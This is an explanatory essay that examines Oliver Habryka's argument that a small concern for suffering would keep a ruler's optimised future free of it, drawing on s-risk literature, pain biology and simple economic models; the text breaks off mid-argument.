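# Whether a Small Concern for Suffering Would Keep an Optimised Future Free of It

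## The argument and its terms

Advanced artificial intelligence might let a single person or a small group decide the future of Earth and perhaps of much of the reachable universe. Writers on the long-term future disagree about how bad that would be if the power went to a tyrant. Some expect cruelty on an unprecedented scale. Others expect that even a tyrant, once secure and well informed, would mostly want what other people want, and that very little kindness would be enough to keep suffering out of a world they could design from scratch.

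Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, defended the optimistic view in April 2026 in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay he wrote quickly and hoped someone would improve on. He imagines that Putin has everything he wants, faces no threat to his hold on Russia, can make himself smarter and wiser, and can learn any fact he likes. Habryka thinks Putin would probably not do terrible things with the world under these conditions, and he thinks the same of nearly everyone. His best guess is that the vast majority of people, including most of those we call bad, would want a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognisably human ways. When commenters pressed him, he said he was "90%+" confident about Putin.

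### Optimising a future, and whose wishes count

Optimising the future means searching through possible outcomes and bringing about the ones that score highest by some set of values. People rarely search so thoroughly. A farmer who wants to sell beef keeps cattle because cattle are the available way of making it. Someone optimising for beef with unlimited technology would compare every physical process that turns raw materials into beef, and a living cow would be one of an enormous number of candidates. Habryka imagines a ruler with this more thorough kind of control. A powerful AI serves the ruler faithfully and talks him out of stupid mistakes, so the outcome depends on what the ruler wants.

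"CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition. A person's extrapolated volition is, roughly, what that person would want after learning more, thinking longer and becoming wiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the risks from AI, set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not help him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolation applies the same reasoning to larger changes in a person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky edited, lists three such changes: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with perhaps some added self-control.

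Yudkowsky also gives a harder case than the boxes, in which Fred decides to kill Steve on the grounds that Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred of Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation, but Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This result depends largely on Fred already wishing to be rid of his hatred, and the definition does not guarantee it for a man who is content to hate.

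"Coherent" refers mainly to a further step that combines the extrapolated volitions of all living humans and acts where they agree. One commenter told Habryka that he should have dropped the word, since he was asking about one man. The distinction matters because Yudkowsky wanted objections to carry extra force in the collective version. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a muddled preference of 60%, and ruling out a narrow range of futures would take less agreement than steering into one. Arbital applies this to animals, arguing that few people would gain much from hurting them once superintelligent machines could supply what people want, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. A lone ruler's extrapolated volition has no such safeguard, so only the ruler's own wishes, including any wish to listen to other people, could keep suffering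 out of the future.

There is also no agreed procedure for computing anyone's extrapolated volition. A commenter who had worked on proposals for one objected that Habryka's conclusion would depend more on the details of the procedure than on psychology. Habryka agreed that the concept needs more work, but thought it was a good enough pointer for this kind of discussion.

### Incidental and intended suffering

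The worst outcomes in this debate are called s-risks, short for suffering risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as one whose bad outcome would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. They cite estimates that a single star might support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. In populations that large, suffering could reach an astronomical scale even if it affected only a tiny fraction of minds. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish between outcomes in which some fraction of the population suffers terribly and outcomes in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones, whether at one moment or over the whole of history. A future could be happy on the whole and still contain more agony than has ever existed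 on Earth. Habryka's conclusion concerns the overall balance, so it is compatible with a good deal of suffering.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts such suffering by cause. Incidental suffering is a by-product of pursuing something else, as when chickens suffer in a crowded shed because the farmer wants to produce cheap meat. Intended suffering, which Baumann calls "agential", occurs because someone wants it to, as when a man keeps an enemy alive in order to go on hurting him. Baumann also has a category for suffering that natural processes cause. It could matter here if a ruler who loved wilderness chose to preserve or spread it, wild animals included, a possibility that one of Habryka's commenters raised.

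Better technology could remove the pain the farmer causes, because he would accept a painless way of making the same meat at the same price. The man with the enemy wants the pain itself, so no improvement in method will remove it.

### The steps of the argument

Habryka first argues that people exaggerate how evil the powerful are. Nations routinely believe that enemy leaders are evil and their own are just. He grants that reaching the top of an autocracy selects somewhat for bad character, but says it must select far more for competence; he would put Putin at about the 90th percentile for evil. He also attributes much of what dictators do to the demands of the job, drawing on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a work of political science about how rulers stay in power. A leader who depends on a small coalition has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and suppress everybody else, whatever he would personally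 prefer. Habryka thinks Putin probably does love adoration and respect, but that neither requires his admirers to suffer. He adds that Putin has friends, people he loves and presumably some sense of beauty.

All that makes a decent outcome likelier without ruling out mass suffering. For that, Habryka relies on four claims.

1. Efficient designs rarely contain suffering. The worry he is answering is that someone might recreate factory farming by accident while optimising the cosmos for something else. He replies that the ideal cow for meat production is not sentient. It is a pile of muscle and fat cells growing on their own, or more likely something resembling a manufacturing plant. He expects the same of software and minds. Suffering "probably" exists because it served an evolutionary purpose, and a mind that someone builds from scratch for another purpose would not inherit the circuitry.

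2. Where an efficient design does involve suffering, "cosmically minuscule amounts of caring-about-suffering" would be enough to route around it. Concern for suffering, in this context, means a preference, held for its own sake, that some being other than oneself suffer less. Its weight is how much of its other goals an agent would give up to prevent one unit of suffering. Habryka's claim is that the weight can be almost nothing and still settle the matter. He offers no calculation, and the claim plainly needs the painless alternative to be nearly as good as the painful one.

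3. A complete lack of concern is unlikely "in humans with intact minds". He leaves "intact" undefined. In the comments he accepts that some people have no concern at all for some others, and doubts that anyone has none for all others. He adds that a ruler who was indifferent to a certain class of person would most likely not create any. Why make lots of copies of something you don't care about?

4. Hatred of particular people does not scale to trillions of victims. Habryka considers this the strongest objection he has heard: a vindictive ruler might torture his enemies for all eternity. If you hate Bob, he says, you can keep Bob on the old Earth and torture him there, and do the same to thousands of others. That would be "pretty bad", but small beside the good the same ruler would do elsewhere. To outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create new people to torture, such as trillions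 of copies of Bob. Habryka thinks this takes a peculiar mixture of a bold bet on decision theory (the theory of rational choice) and an "oddly enlightened" view of other people's values. Presumably he means that the ruler would have to believe that hurting a copy counts as hurting Bob, and that each further copy counts again.

The claim about efficient designs rests on what Habryka calls the high-dimensionality of value, meaning that values depend on many separate features of the world, so outcomes can differ in very many ways that matter. He seems to reason that if designs can vary in thousands of respects, the best one for a given purpose will be an extreme instance of that purpose, and will keep some further feature, such as the capacity to suffer, only if that feature helps. Where the capacity to suffer does help, the argument relies on concern for suffering instead. Habryka's conclusion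 can therefore hold even if he is wrong about some efficient designs, provided that the ruler has a little concern and that it covers the beings in question.

Concern for suffering does not guard against hatred in the same way, because someone can wish the world well and make an exception for a person they hate. According to Habryka, the damage is limited because few hatreds are scope-sensitive. A preference is scope-sensitive when its strength keeps growing with the number of beings affected. He says the same about the wish to have people around to terrorise. A ruler might keep some, but probably would not want to fill the universe with them.

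He takes more seriously the possibility that a ruler would create crowds of admirers, or whole countries to conquer. He responds with the same efficiency argument he made about farming, where his example was the cow. If a ruler wants a mind only to adore him or lose a war to him, he guesses, the version best suited to the role will have little capacity for suffering left.

The argument does not cover people with a taste for torture itself, with no particular victim in mind. Habryka told one commenter that such a person would be a "much trickier" case and a much rarer one, and put the chance that Putin has the trait at about 3%, an off-the-cuff estimate. He also thinks that a mind bent on destroying the future in this way would need a fanatical devotion that rarely survives the competition for high office. He claims only that such minds are rare, and agrees that there can be minds that would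 want others to suffer in full depth, however long they reflected.

### What he leaves open

Habryka expects most animals and most AI systems to end up very far from human values as they grow wiser, and he thinks even humans might diverge radically from one another. He says explicitly that his argument does not rest on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks.

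Habryka uses Putin as a "foil" for someone with a capable, obedient AI, not to predict what Putin himself would do with absolute power. He writes that most real routes to such power "would probably be much dumber". One commenter worried less about the values Putin would hold after reflection than about the chance that he would not reflect well at all. Habryka agreed that this depends on how such a person came to power, but he finds it hard to imagine a man with centuries ahead of him never choosing to become more intelligent. A commenter replied that Putin could do that without changing his values.

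He does not treat everyone's values as equally good, and would prefer his own. He also thinks it important that many people have a say, and does not want to reward whoever races fastest for control. He considers committing to "blow it all up" rather than hand the future to the person who did most to endanger everyone.

Habryka thinks a dictator's extrapolated values would very probably be better than three alternatives: the extrapolated values of a random non-human mammal, the values of a present-day language model such as Claude or ChatGPT acting with no human to defer to, and a future that is basically empty. Arbital cautions that extrapolated animals might want something horrible, such as to rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Habryka directs his argument at people who would sooner rush to build American AI than let China align one to Xi Jinping. He writes that it would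 be an "exceptionally dumb choice" to keep Putin's values out of the future at a much greater risk of leaving it empty. Several commenters would prefer the empty future.

### Hell as a small target

A related idea is older than Habryka's essay. One forum commenter, paraphrasing Yudkowsky, wrote that the space of possible futures has an enormous number of dimensions, and that good futures fill a tiny region of it. Terrible futures may fill a larger region, but it is still tiny. In this picture, nearly all other futures have no value either way because they contain hardly any conscious experience. Someone who aims an AI at a good future and misses will therefore almost certainly get a lifeless one.

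Yudkowsky's own version concerns the design of AI systems. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page last updated in 2017, he calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He writes that most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us, whereas a fate worse than death is "a much smaller target". The AI would have to want, or at least pick out, particular regions of very low value. He hedges the claim with "we sure hope so".

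The size of the target is reassuring about only some accidents. Yudkowsky also warns on Arbital that an AI with a complete description of human values is one sign error away from an AI that pursues their exact opposite, so he advises against giving early systems such a description. An AI that carries out a ruler's extrapolated volition would need a very similar description. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Habryka's scenario is therefore closer to the worst outcomes than a badly aimed AI with a meaningless goal is, even if everyone involved means well.

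Yudkowsky allows for the possibility that some people may want others to suffer. The Arbital page on extrapolated volition considers whether 90% of humanity would, even after reflection, accept a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note conceding Thomas Cederborg's point about bargaining over the future. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want a Hell for everyone but themselves, that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, and that a lottery makes one person dictator if talks fail. With Heaven valued at 1, the lottery's expected value for everyone else is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand the whole future in return for not holding the lottery, and the others would have reason to agree.

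## Whether efficient designs would involve suffering

Habryka's argument is easiest to defend if good engineering leaves suffering out, as it does with the ideal cow in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. Cows have brains because their ancestors had to find grass, avoid predators and raise calves. A producer with unlimited technology could feed muscle and fat cells directly and would have no use for the brain. A brain would even reduce the amount of meat produced, since energy that an animal spends on walking about or being frightened doesn't end up as meat. Habryka expects good engineering to leave suffering out of minds designed for a purpose too.

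Replacing cows with meat grown in a vat is an easy case, because muscle cells don't need to notice danger, learn from mistakes or decide what to do next. A robot miner or an artificial scientist would need to do these things, and pain seems to help animals do them.

### West's argument from laziness

West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, made a similar case nine years before Habryka. He had once been a pessimist because of what technology did to farming. Chickens used to need time outdoors, or they would develop a vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins allowed farmers to keep them inside for life, and antibiotics allowed farmers to pack them closely. Technology had made the cheapest method crueller, and West expected more of the same. An acquaintance in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, changed his mind with an argument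 that West sets out in eight steps:

1. Humans are generally lazy, not evil.
2. So we should expect future suffering only where it lets people be lazier.
3. The most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering.
4. So people will move towards painless solutions as technology progresses.
5. People are also generally willing to make a small effort to reduce suffering.
6. Technology will make the necessary effort smaller.
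7. So the future will contain less net suffering.
8. So the future will be good.

His examples come mostly from farm work. Farmers gave up horses and mules once cars and trucks could do the same jobs. Harvesting cocoa doesn't require a conscious harvester, so he expects robots to replace slaves there too. As evidence that people will make a small effort to avoid suffering, he notes that some shoppers pay extra for slave-free chocolate, while no comparable group seeks out slave-produced chocolate.

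Several readers questioned the last steps. The number of suffering minds can rise even as their share of the population falls. If the share fell a thousandfold while the population grew a millionfold, a thousand times as many minds would suffer. West answered that he meant net suffering and reworded the step. Another reader asked why he had concluded that the future would be good, when the argument seemed to show only that it would be better than the present. He had assumed that a world that keeps improving must eventually become good, but its improvement could level off while it is still bad.

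Brian Tomasik, who has written about future suffering since 2011, objected that avoiding suffering by avoiding consciousness also eliminates happiness. He also doubted that human values would last. He put the chance of a future very alien to our values at perhaps 80% or more, and the chance that such a future would be bad on balance at 50%, which together give at least a 40% chance of a bad future. West replied that if the alien futures average out at about zero value, any chance of a future with human values should make the expected value positive. Habryka could say the same, because he expects rulers to want happy beings for their own sake.

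One commenter thought West had cause and effect backwards. In this commenter's view, people who already cared about farm animals started the work on growing meat from cells, and changing moral views did more than industrialisation to end American slavery. If so, somebody who minds the suffering has to look for painless methods, because improving technology doesn't produce them by itself. This is a better objection to West, who describes markets and ordinary technical progress, than to Habryka, who imagines an AI that searches every possible design and would find the painless ones whether or not it was looking for them.

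In the strongest replies to the efficiency premise, commenters described uses for minds that suffer. The easiest way to live out a historical or fantasy story might be to simulate a world full of conscious characters. The easiest ways to motivate digital minds, punish them or experiment on them might also hurt them. Another commenter suggested that suffering may have something to do with learning. West said he would be surprised if it did, but he agreed that his premise becomes less reasonable the more uses suffering has.

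### Why trucks replaced mules

Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, disputes the lesson West draws from work animals. Trucks replaced mules because mules are weak and tire easily, and farmers would have replaced them even if they had felt nothing. Buhler calls the past link between efficiency and less suffering a lucky coincidence. He sees no reason to expect it to continue with digital minds, which won't have an animal's physical limits.

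He is right about mules, but the premise doesn't depend only on history. In the discussion under Buhler's post, West brought up quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. If somebody showed him a sorting algorithm that suffered while it worked, he would be fairly confident that it was less efficient than quicksort. Suffering presumably takes some machinery that does something other than sorting. Buhler was sympathetic to this where the suffering motivates the algorithm, but he kept his objection for cases such as scientific experiments in which sentience plays a key role.

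West didn't know whether quicksort is a good guide to more complicated algorithms, though he would have been surprised if anyone were more than 90% sure it isn't. He had grown less optimistic since 2017. Buhler quotes a later comment in which West wonders whether the most efficient paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, is "one that's really sad about the lack of paperclips".

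### What pain does for an animal

Whether sadness would help such a machine depends on what bad feelings are for. Most of the evidence on this concerns pain. *Pain* (2023), an evolutionary account, defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage. Because this definition requires unpleasantness, an animal could detect damage without being in pain.

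Pain probably functions partly as an alarm. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) uses body temperature to explain how this might work. As the day warms up, small adjustments, such as sweating a little more, keep an animal's temperature in a safe range. If the animal suddenly enters a dangerously hot place, these adjustments are too slow. According to the paper's ALARM theory, the most basic kind of conscious arousal then makes the temperature signal override all others, and the animal flees.

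Pain also changes what an animal does later. *Pain, decisions, and actions* (Wiech and Tracey, 2013) reviews research on how pain draws attention, disrupts other thinking and teaches people and animals what to avoid. Pain also makes an animal guard an injured body part so that it can heal, according to *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (2025).

*The value of consciousness* (2025) offers a more general theory, in which feelings evolved to give a creature a rough sense of how good or bad something is for its survival and reproduction. An animal disgusted by rotten food doesn't need to know about bacteria. This theory gives Habryka some support, since a designer could build knowledge of bacteria into a machine, which would then have less need of disgust.

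Even in animals, feeling more pain isn't always useful. *Pain* points out that an animal under attack would be helpless if it felt its injuries at full strength, so the brain can reduce pain when the animal needs to fight or run.

### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and most of them get badly hurt. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five patients with one genetic form of the condition, all of whom had injured themselves many times. Three had bitten off the tip of their tongue in childhood, and three had broken bones in their arms and legs. Four of the five had the same mutation, so they may be more alike than patients in general.

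*Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* (2024) describes a Turkish boy whose condition was noticed at 15 months, when hot liquid burned his face, neck and body, apparently without causing him pain. At 18 months his development and comprehension were normal, but he bit himself and knocked his head, and he fractured his skull several times.

People with a related disorder cannot feel pain or temperature and cannot sweat. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis* (2025), they often lose fingers or other body parts and damage their large joints through repeated injury, even though they can still sense touch, vibration and the position of their limbs. Apparently those senses don't provide enough warning, or don't provide it forcefully enough.

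*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) cites older figures in which nearly 20% of children with the condition died before the age of three. The lack of pain can't explain all of these deaths, because the children also don't sweat and can die of overheating. Survival has improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and constant supervision, so other people can evidently provide some of the protection that pain normally does.

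Some people who feel little pain fare better. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019) describes a 66-year-old woman who needed no painkillers after normally painful hand surgery. She had often cut and burned herself throughout her life without feeling it, and the wounds had healed quickly.

These cases are good evidence that a body needs a damage signal that can change behaviour, but weak evidence that the signal has to hurt. In most of these conditions, the nerves never transmit the signal, so patients lose the information along with the unpleasantness. A fair test would need people who pull their hands away from hot stoves, and learn not to touch them again, without finding the heat unpleasant.

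### Whether something painless could do the same work

Some philosophers think pain's protective role can be separated from distress. *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* (2025) discusses the philosopher Colin Klein's theory that pain is a command from the body to protect it. On this theory, painfulness is a further command about the pain itself, and serves to protect us as agents. Klein's account of painfulness has critics, but if something like it is true, a designer might be able to keep the command to protect the body and leave out the distress. The alarm in the ALARM theory also seems easy to build without any feeling, since a circuit breaker overrides everything else when the current gets too high and hardly anyone thinks it suffers.

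But a circuit breaker doesn't have to learn or choose its own goals. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wrote the chapter *Suffering* (2016), holds that suffering "is necessary for autonomous self-motivation" and for truly intelligent behaviour to emerge. In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020), Agarwal and Edelman take this possibility seriously, citing simulations in which a mixture of good states after success and bad states after failure motivated agents better than good states alone.

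*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) reports a similar result from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Agents whose reward also depended on what they had expected and on how well they were doing relative to some standard were less happy than the others, but learned faster.

Happiness in such a simulation is only a number, and it isn't clear that a low number has to correspond to anything bad. Suppose an agent adds up its rewards over an endless future, giving each step's reward a fraction γ of the weight of the one before. If a designer adds the same amount *c* to every reward, the total for every possible course of action rises by *c*/(1 − γ), so the best course of action is still the best, even if every reward is now positive. To choose well, the agent needs a difference between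 better and worse outcomes, which could in principle be the difference between very pleasant and pleasant. This weakens the inference that misery is useful because error signals are, but it doesn't prove that an agent could learn equally fast without bad feelings, since nobody knows how feelings relate to rewards.

Agarwal and Edelman ask how a conscious machine could work well without suffering. They reject removing its sense of self or its bad feelings, because they think an effective conscious agent needs both. They prefer to train the machine to identify with bare awareness, as some Buddhist meditators try to do. Bad feelings would still occur and guide its behaviour, but the machine would no longer experience them as happening to itself. They also suggest switching off the sense of self during routine work, with simple "sentinel" programs to bring it back in emergencies. They leave open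 whether either idea would prevent suffering without harming performance. The second would still allow distress in emergencies.

In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) recommends building minds that aren't conscious at all, which might be safer. His clearest example of a system with almost no potential for consciousness is a lookup table, which stores a response to every possible input. A table that behaved intelligently would have to be astronomically large, so in this case the design least likely to suffer is also extremely inefficient. Hoel lists more practical techniques, such as training a shallower network to imitate a deeper one.

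He also cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude. The researchers identified something like a global workspace, a shared channel that makes information available throughout a system. One leading theory equates such a workspace with consciousness. When the researchers disabled much of the channel, Claude kept most of its language ability but became worse at multi-step reasoning. Other researchers dispute whether this was a workspace in the theory's sense, and even a conscious system need not suffer. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that better engineering will eliminate consciousness, because the channel that resembled a workspace helped Claude reason.

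Designers also might not start from scratch. One of West's commenters pointed out that the easiest route to capable digital minds might be to copy human brains, which are already conscious. Designers could perhaps edit the suffering out afterwards. But Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that happy copies may not be the most productive, since anxious or unhappy ones might work harder. With enough time and intelligence, Habryka's ruler could replace the copies with a more efficient design, but efficiency alone would remove the suffering only if that design were painless.

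### Suffering inside larger systems

A mind that seems content might contain parts that suffer. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik calls such parts suffering subroutines. An advanced AI might run huge numbers of small learning programs to help with large computations, and some of these programs might resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer.

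Sotala and Gloor explain why such programs might have more bad feelings than good ones. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fear making us want to escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers would have much more use for quick, predictable reactions to trouble than for play and friendship. The theory is about human emotions, and a reaction to trouble could be automatic, so this only shows how an efficient system might contain suffering without much happiness.

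In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, Tomasik considers whether even very simple processes might matter morally. If they do, he writes, a simulated paradise could be full of "silent, voiceless suffering" in the processes that run it, and the total amount of computation might predict suffering better than the kindness of whoever is in charge. On this view, no efficient design could be assumed free of suffering, because every design involves some computation.

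Tomasik's own examples suggest how little we know about such processes. In one, 20 programs write to the same part of a disk, one after another. If each program's goal is to keep its own data there, 19 fail, but if the goal is only for some data to be there, all 20 succeed for as long as the disk lasts. He is "very undecided" about how much weight to give simple subroutines. There is a stronger case for worrying about complex ones, such as learning agents with some awareness of themselves.

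Large simulations raise a similar worry, and there is less doubt that they would contain beings who can suffer. Tomasik expects an advanced civilisation to simulate evolution on many planets, partly to estimate what kinds of aliens exist, and to simulate wars in fine detail before fighting them. Even a paperclip maximiser would have reason to do science. He estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonising space would increase total suffering, not counting any happiness it would also create.

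The AI in these examples needs information, and it may be able to get it using fewer resources. Astronomers predict eclipses without simulating every rock on the Moon. But people are harder to predict, and nobody knows how accurately one could predict a frightened soldier's actions without simulating something that is frightened. Medical research has the same difficulty. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) mentions the possibility of giving conscious AI systems psychiatric conditions to study how these develop over many years. A model without the illness might be good enough for some questions but misleading for others.

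### When the goal includes a mind

A robot can mine ore whether or not it is conscious, but some goals require conscious beings. A ruler might want admirers who really love him, a rival country that really resists, or a living copy of ancient Rome with real Romans in it.

Habryka gives much the same answer for admirers and opponents as for the cow, and it is a good answer if the ruler only wants a convincing performance. Video game characters already scream and fall down without anyone being hurt.

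One of Habryka's commenters thought that something similar might satisfy people who enjoy having power over others, since they want the enjoyment and could perhaps have it without the subjects. Habryka disagrees, replying that one could redescribe any preference as a wish for the feeling of satisfying it, and that he would be surprised if most people settled for the feeling. If most people want the real thing, a ruler who wants admirers may want real ones. He would also know the difference, because in Habryka's scenario he can learn any fact he likes. Hoel similarly expects people to treat non-conscious AI as an "ersatz replacement" for conscious company, even when it does the job equally well. No experiment supports this prediction, but it fits how most people feel about friends.

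Real admirers could still be happy. Habryka thinks their suffering would probably make the adoration slightly worse, and this seems right for a ruler who wants people to love him. It is less plausible for opponents, because an army that feels no fear and doesn't mind losing is not much like the armies that conquerors have defeated. A ruler who wants a real war may want the enemy to be afraid, even if he takes no pleasure in anyone's pain.

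Recreating history realistically without suffering would be even harder, because much of history consists of people suffering. A Black Death that distressed nobody would be a different event. Similarly, a ruler who wants authentic wilderness might reject deer that feel no pain, even if they ran convincingly from wolves.

Another commenter accused Habryka of a double standard. According to the commenter, Habryka seems to think that a dictator would have to care about the "full depth and complexity" of other people's suffering before filling the universe with slaves who can feel it. Yet Habryka expects the same dictator to fill the universe with people who are happy in specifically human ways, without giving a strong argument that the dictator cares about the full depth of their happiness.

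The objection also shows that the high dimensionality of value can count against Habryka's argument. If a mind is only a tool, a more thorough search should remove whatever doesn't help with the task. But if the ruler values many features of real people for their own sake, a more thorough search will produce minds more like real people, who can suffer. The ruler could still ask for Romans who never feel grief or terror, but he would have to care enough about their suffering to accept that they would be less like real Romans.

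## How much concern is needed to avoid useful suffering

If some efficient designs do involve suffering, Habryka relies on a minuscule amount of concern to avoid it. One commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* replied that this is enough only if avoiding the suffering sacrifices a minuscule amount of efficiency and the ruler has no opposing motive.

Simple arithmetic helps show when Habryka is right. The models below are illustrations made for this text, and nobody has measured the numbers in them.

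### A cost and a weight

Suppose a ruler has *R* units of resources and two ways of using them. Method A turns each unit of resources into 1 unit of some good and *s* units of suffering. Method B turns each unit into 1 − *c* units of the good and no suffering, so *c* is the share of output the ruler loses by avoiding suffering. The good could be anything the ruler wants more of, such as beef, scientific discoveries or happy people.

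His concern for suffering has weight *w*, so he would give up *w* units of the good to prevent one unit of suffering. Suppose his values are also linear, so that the millionth unit of anything counts as much as the first. Then using method A for everything is worth *R*(1 − *ws*) to him, and using method B is worth *R*(1 − *c*). He chooses B when *ws* is greater than *c*.

If *s* = 1 and *w* = 0.00001, the ruler would give up one unit of the good to prevent 100,000 units of suffering. He would accept losing a millionth of the good to avoid the suffering, but he would accept losing 1% only if *w* were more than a thousand times larger.

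*R* has dropped out of the comparison, so it makes no difference how rich he is. If his values are linear, losing 1% of a galaxy's output is as bad for him as gaining another 1% would be good. Anyone who expects him not to care about the last 1% because he already owns so much is assuming that his values are not linear.

The amount of suffering per unit of output matters as much as the weight. If only one worker in a thousand suffers, *s* falls to 0.001 and *ws* to 0.00000001, and the same ruler would not give up even a millionth of output to prevent that suffering. A small weight is therefore least useful where suffering is rare. But a star might support 10²⁵ minds, and one in a thousand of those is 10²² minds.

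A ruler could also reduce suffering without eliminating it. Suppose that halving it lowers output by one part in a million, and halving it again lowers output by another ten parts in a million. With *s* = 1 and *w* = 0.00001, the first halving prevents half a unit of suffering, which is worth five millionths of a unit of the good to him, so he accepts the loss. The second would prevent a quarter of a unit, worth two and a half millionths. That is less than the ten millionths he would lose, so he leaves half of the suffering in place.

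The calculation changes again while an economy is growing. Imagine output doubles every cycle and the ruler wants as much of it as possible at the end. Losing a millionth of output in any cycle, however early, leaves him with a millionth less at the end. But the early cycles contain little suffering, because the economy is still small. With the same weight, he would use the painful method until the last four cycles, then switch to the painless one. He would still avoid about 94% of the suffering, since most of it would have happened near the end.

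### Values that flatten out

Most people don't value goods linearly, at least for their own use. A second palace adds less to a dictator's life than the first. A common way to model this is to value goods by their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same amount. The dictator then tries to maximise ln(goods) − *w* × suffering.

A weight of 0.00001 now means that one unit of suffering is as bad for him as losing one part in 100,000 of everything he has, so a thousand units are about as bad as losing 1%. If *s* = 1, he accepts the 1% loss once *R* passes about 1,000, though between 1,000 and 1,010 he would use a mixture of the two methods. Once *R* passes about 900,000, he would give up 90% of his output to avoid causing any suffering.

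Under these assumptions Habryka is right, and almost any weight on suffering is enough if the ruler has enough resources. The assumptions seem reasonable for a dictator who mainly wants luxuries and admiration, because another galaxy would add little for him. They fit less well if he wants a universe full of flourishing people, as Habryka hopes he will. If two happy planets are twice as good as one, his values are close to linear, and giving up 1% of his resources means 1% fewer happy planets. So if both rulers gave suffering the same tiny weight, an ambitious, benevolent one might tolerate suffering that a selfish one would give up resources to avoid. In practice the benevolent ruler would probably give it more weight, since someone who cares that much about other people's happiness is likely to care about their suffering as well.

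Concern can flatten out too. Suppose the ruler values goods linearly, but his concern stops growing after a million units of suffering. Suffering can then count against method A by at most 0.00001 × 1,000,000, or 10 units of the good. If method B loses one millionth of the good, it loses 10 units when *R* reaches 10 million. Below that point he uses method B and causes no suffering. Above it he switches to method A and causes more than 10 million units, with no upper limit as *R* grows. Habryka needs hatred to flatten out in this way, because otherwise it would fill the universe with victims, but he needs concern to keep growing. Whether people's concern does flatten out is a question for psychology.

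The value of goods and the ruler's concern about suffering could also both flatten out as quantities grow. If his concern is *w* × ln(1 + suffering), he accepts the 1% loss only once *R* passes about 10⁴³⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The table compares the four cases, with *s* = 1 and *w* = 0.00001 throughout.

| How the ruler values things | Cost of one in a million | Cost of 1% |
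|---|---|---|
| Goods and suffering both linear | Accepts at any *R* | Refuses at any *R* |
| Goods logarithmic, suffering linear | Accepts once *R* passes about 0.1 | Accepts once *R* passes about 1,000 |
| Goods linear, concern capped at a million units | Accepts until *R* passes about 10 million | Refuses at any *R* |
| Goods and suffering both logarithmic | Accepts once *R* passes about 0.1 | Accepts once *R* passes about 10⁴³⁶ |

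### What the painless design would cost

A linear ruler who gives suffering a tiny weight will avoid it only if *c* is tiny too. Habryka's appeal to high-dimensional values might suggest that *c* must be tiny, because if engineers can choose among an enormous number of designs, some painless one will surely be almost as good as the best.

Suppose the engineers can compare 10¹² designs, and a random 1% of these are free of suffering, so that suffering neither helps nor hurts performance. They then have 10¹⁰ painless designs to choose from, and *c* is the gap between the best of those and the best of all 10¹².

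The size of that gap depends on how rare very good designs are. If performance is spread uniformly up to some ceiling, the best of *N* designs typically falls short of the ceiling by about 1/*N*. The best painless design is then about one part in 10¹⁰ worse than the best overall, so a minuscule weight on suffering would be enough to make the painless design preferable.

Now suppose performance has no ceiling and has an exponential tail, meaning that each equal step up in performance makes designs rarer by the same factor. The performance of the best design then grows with the logarithm of the number of designs. The logarithm of 10¹⁰ is ten twelfths of the logarithm of 10¹², so the best painless design is about 17% worse.

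Even more performance is lost with a Pareto tail, in which a few designs are far better than all the others. With an exponent of 2, designs that are twice as good are four times as rare, at every level, and the best performance grows with the square root of the number of designs. The best performance is therefore about 1,000,000 for the whole set and 100,000 for the painless designs, a loss of 90%.

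With *s* = 1, a linear ruler would need to put a weight above 0.17 on suffering to accept the loss from avoiding it in the exponential case, and above 0.9 in the Pareto case, which means minding one unit of suffering almost as much as losing one unit of what he most wants.

Habryka might reply that 10¹² designs is far too few. A larger number would help him in some cases:

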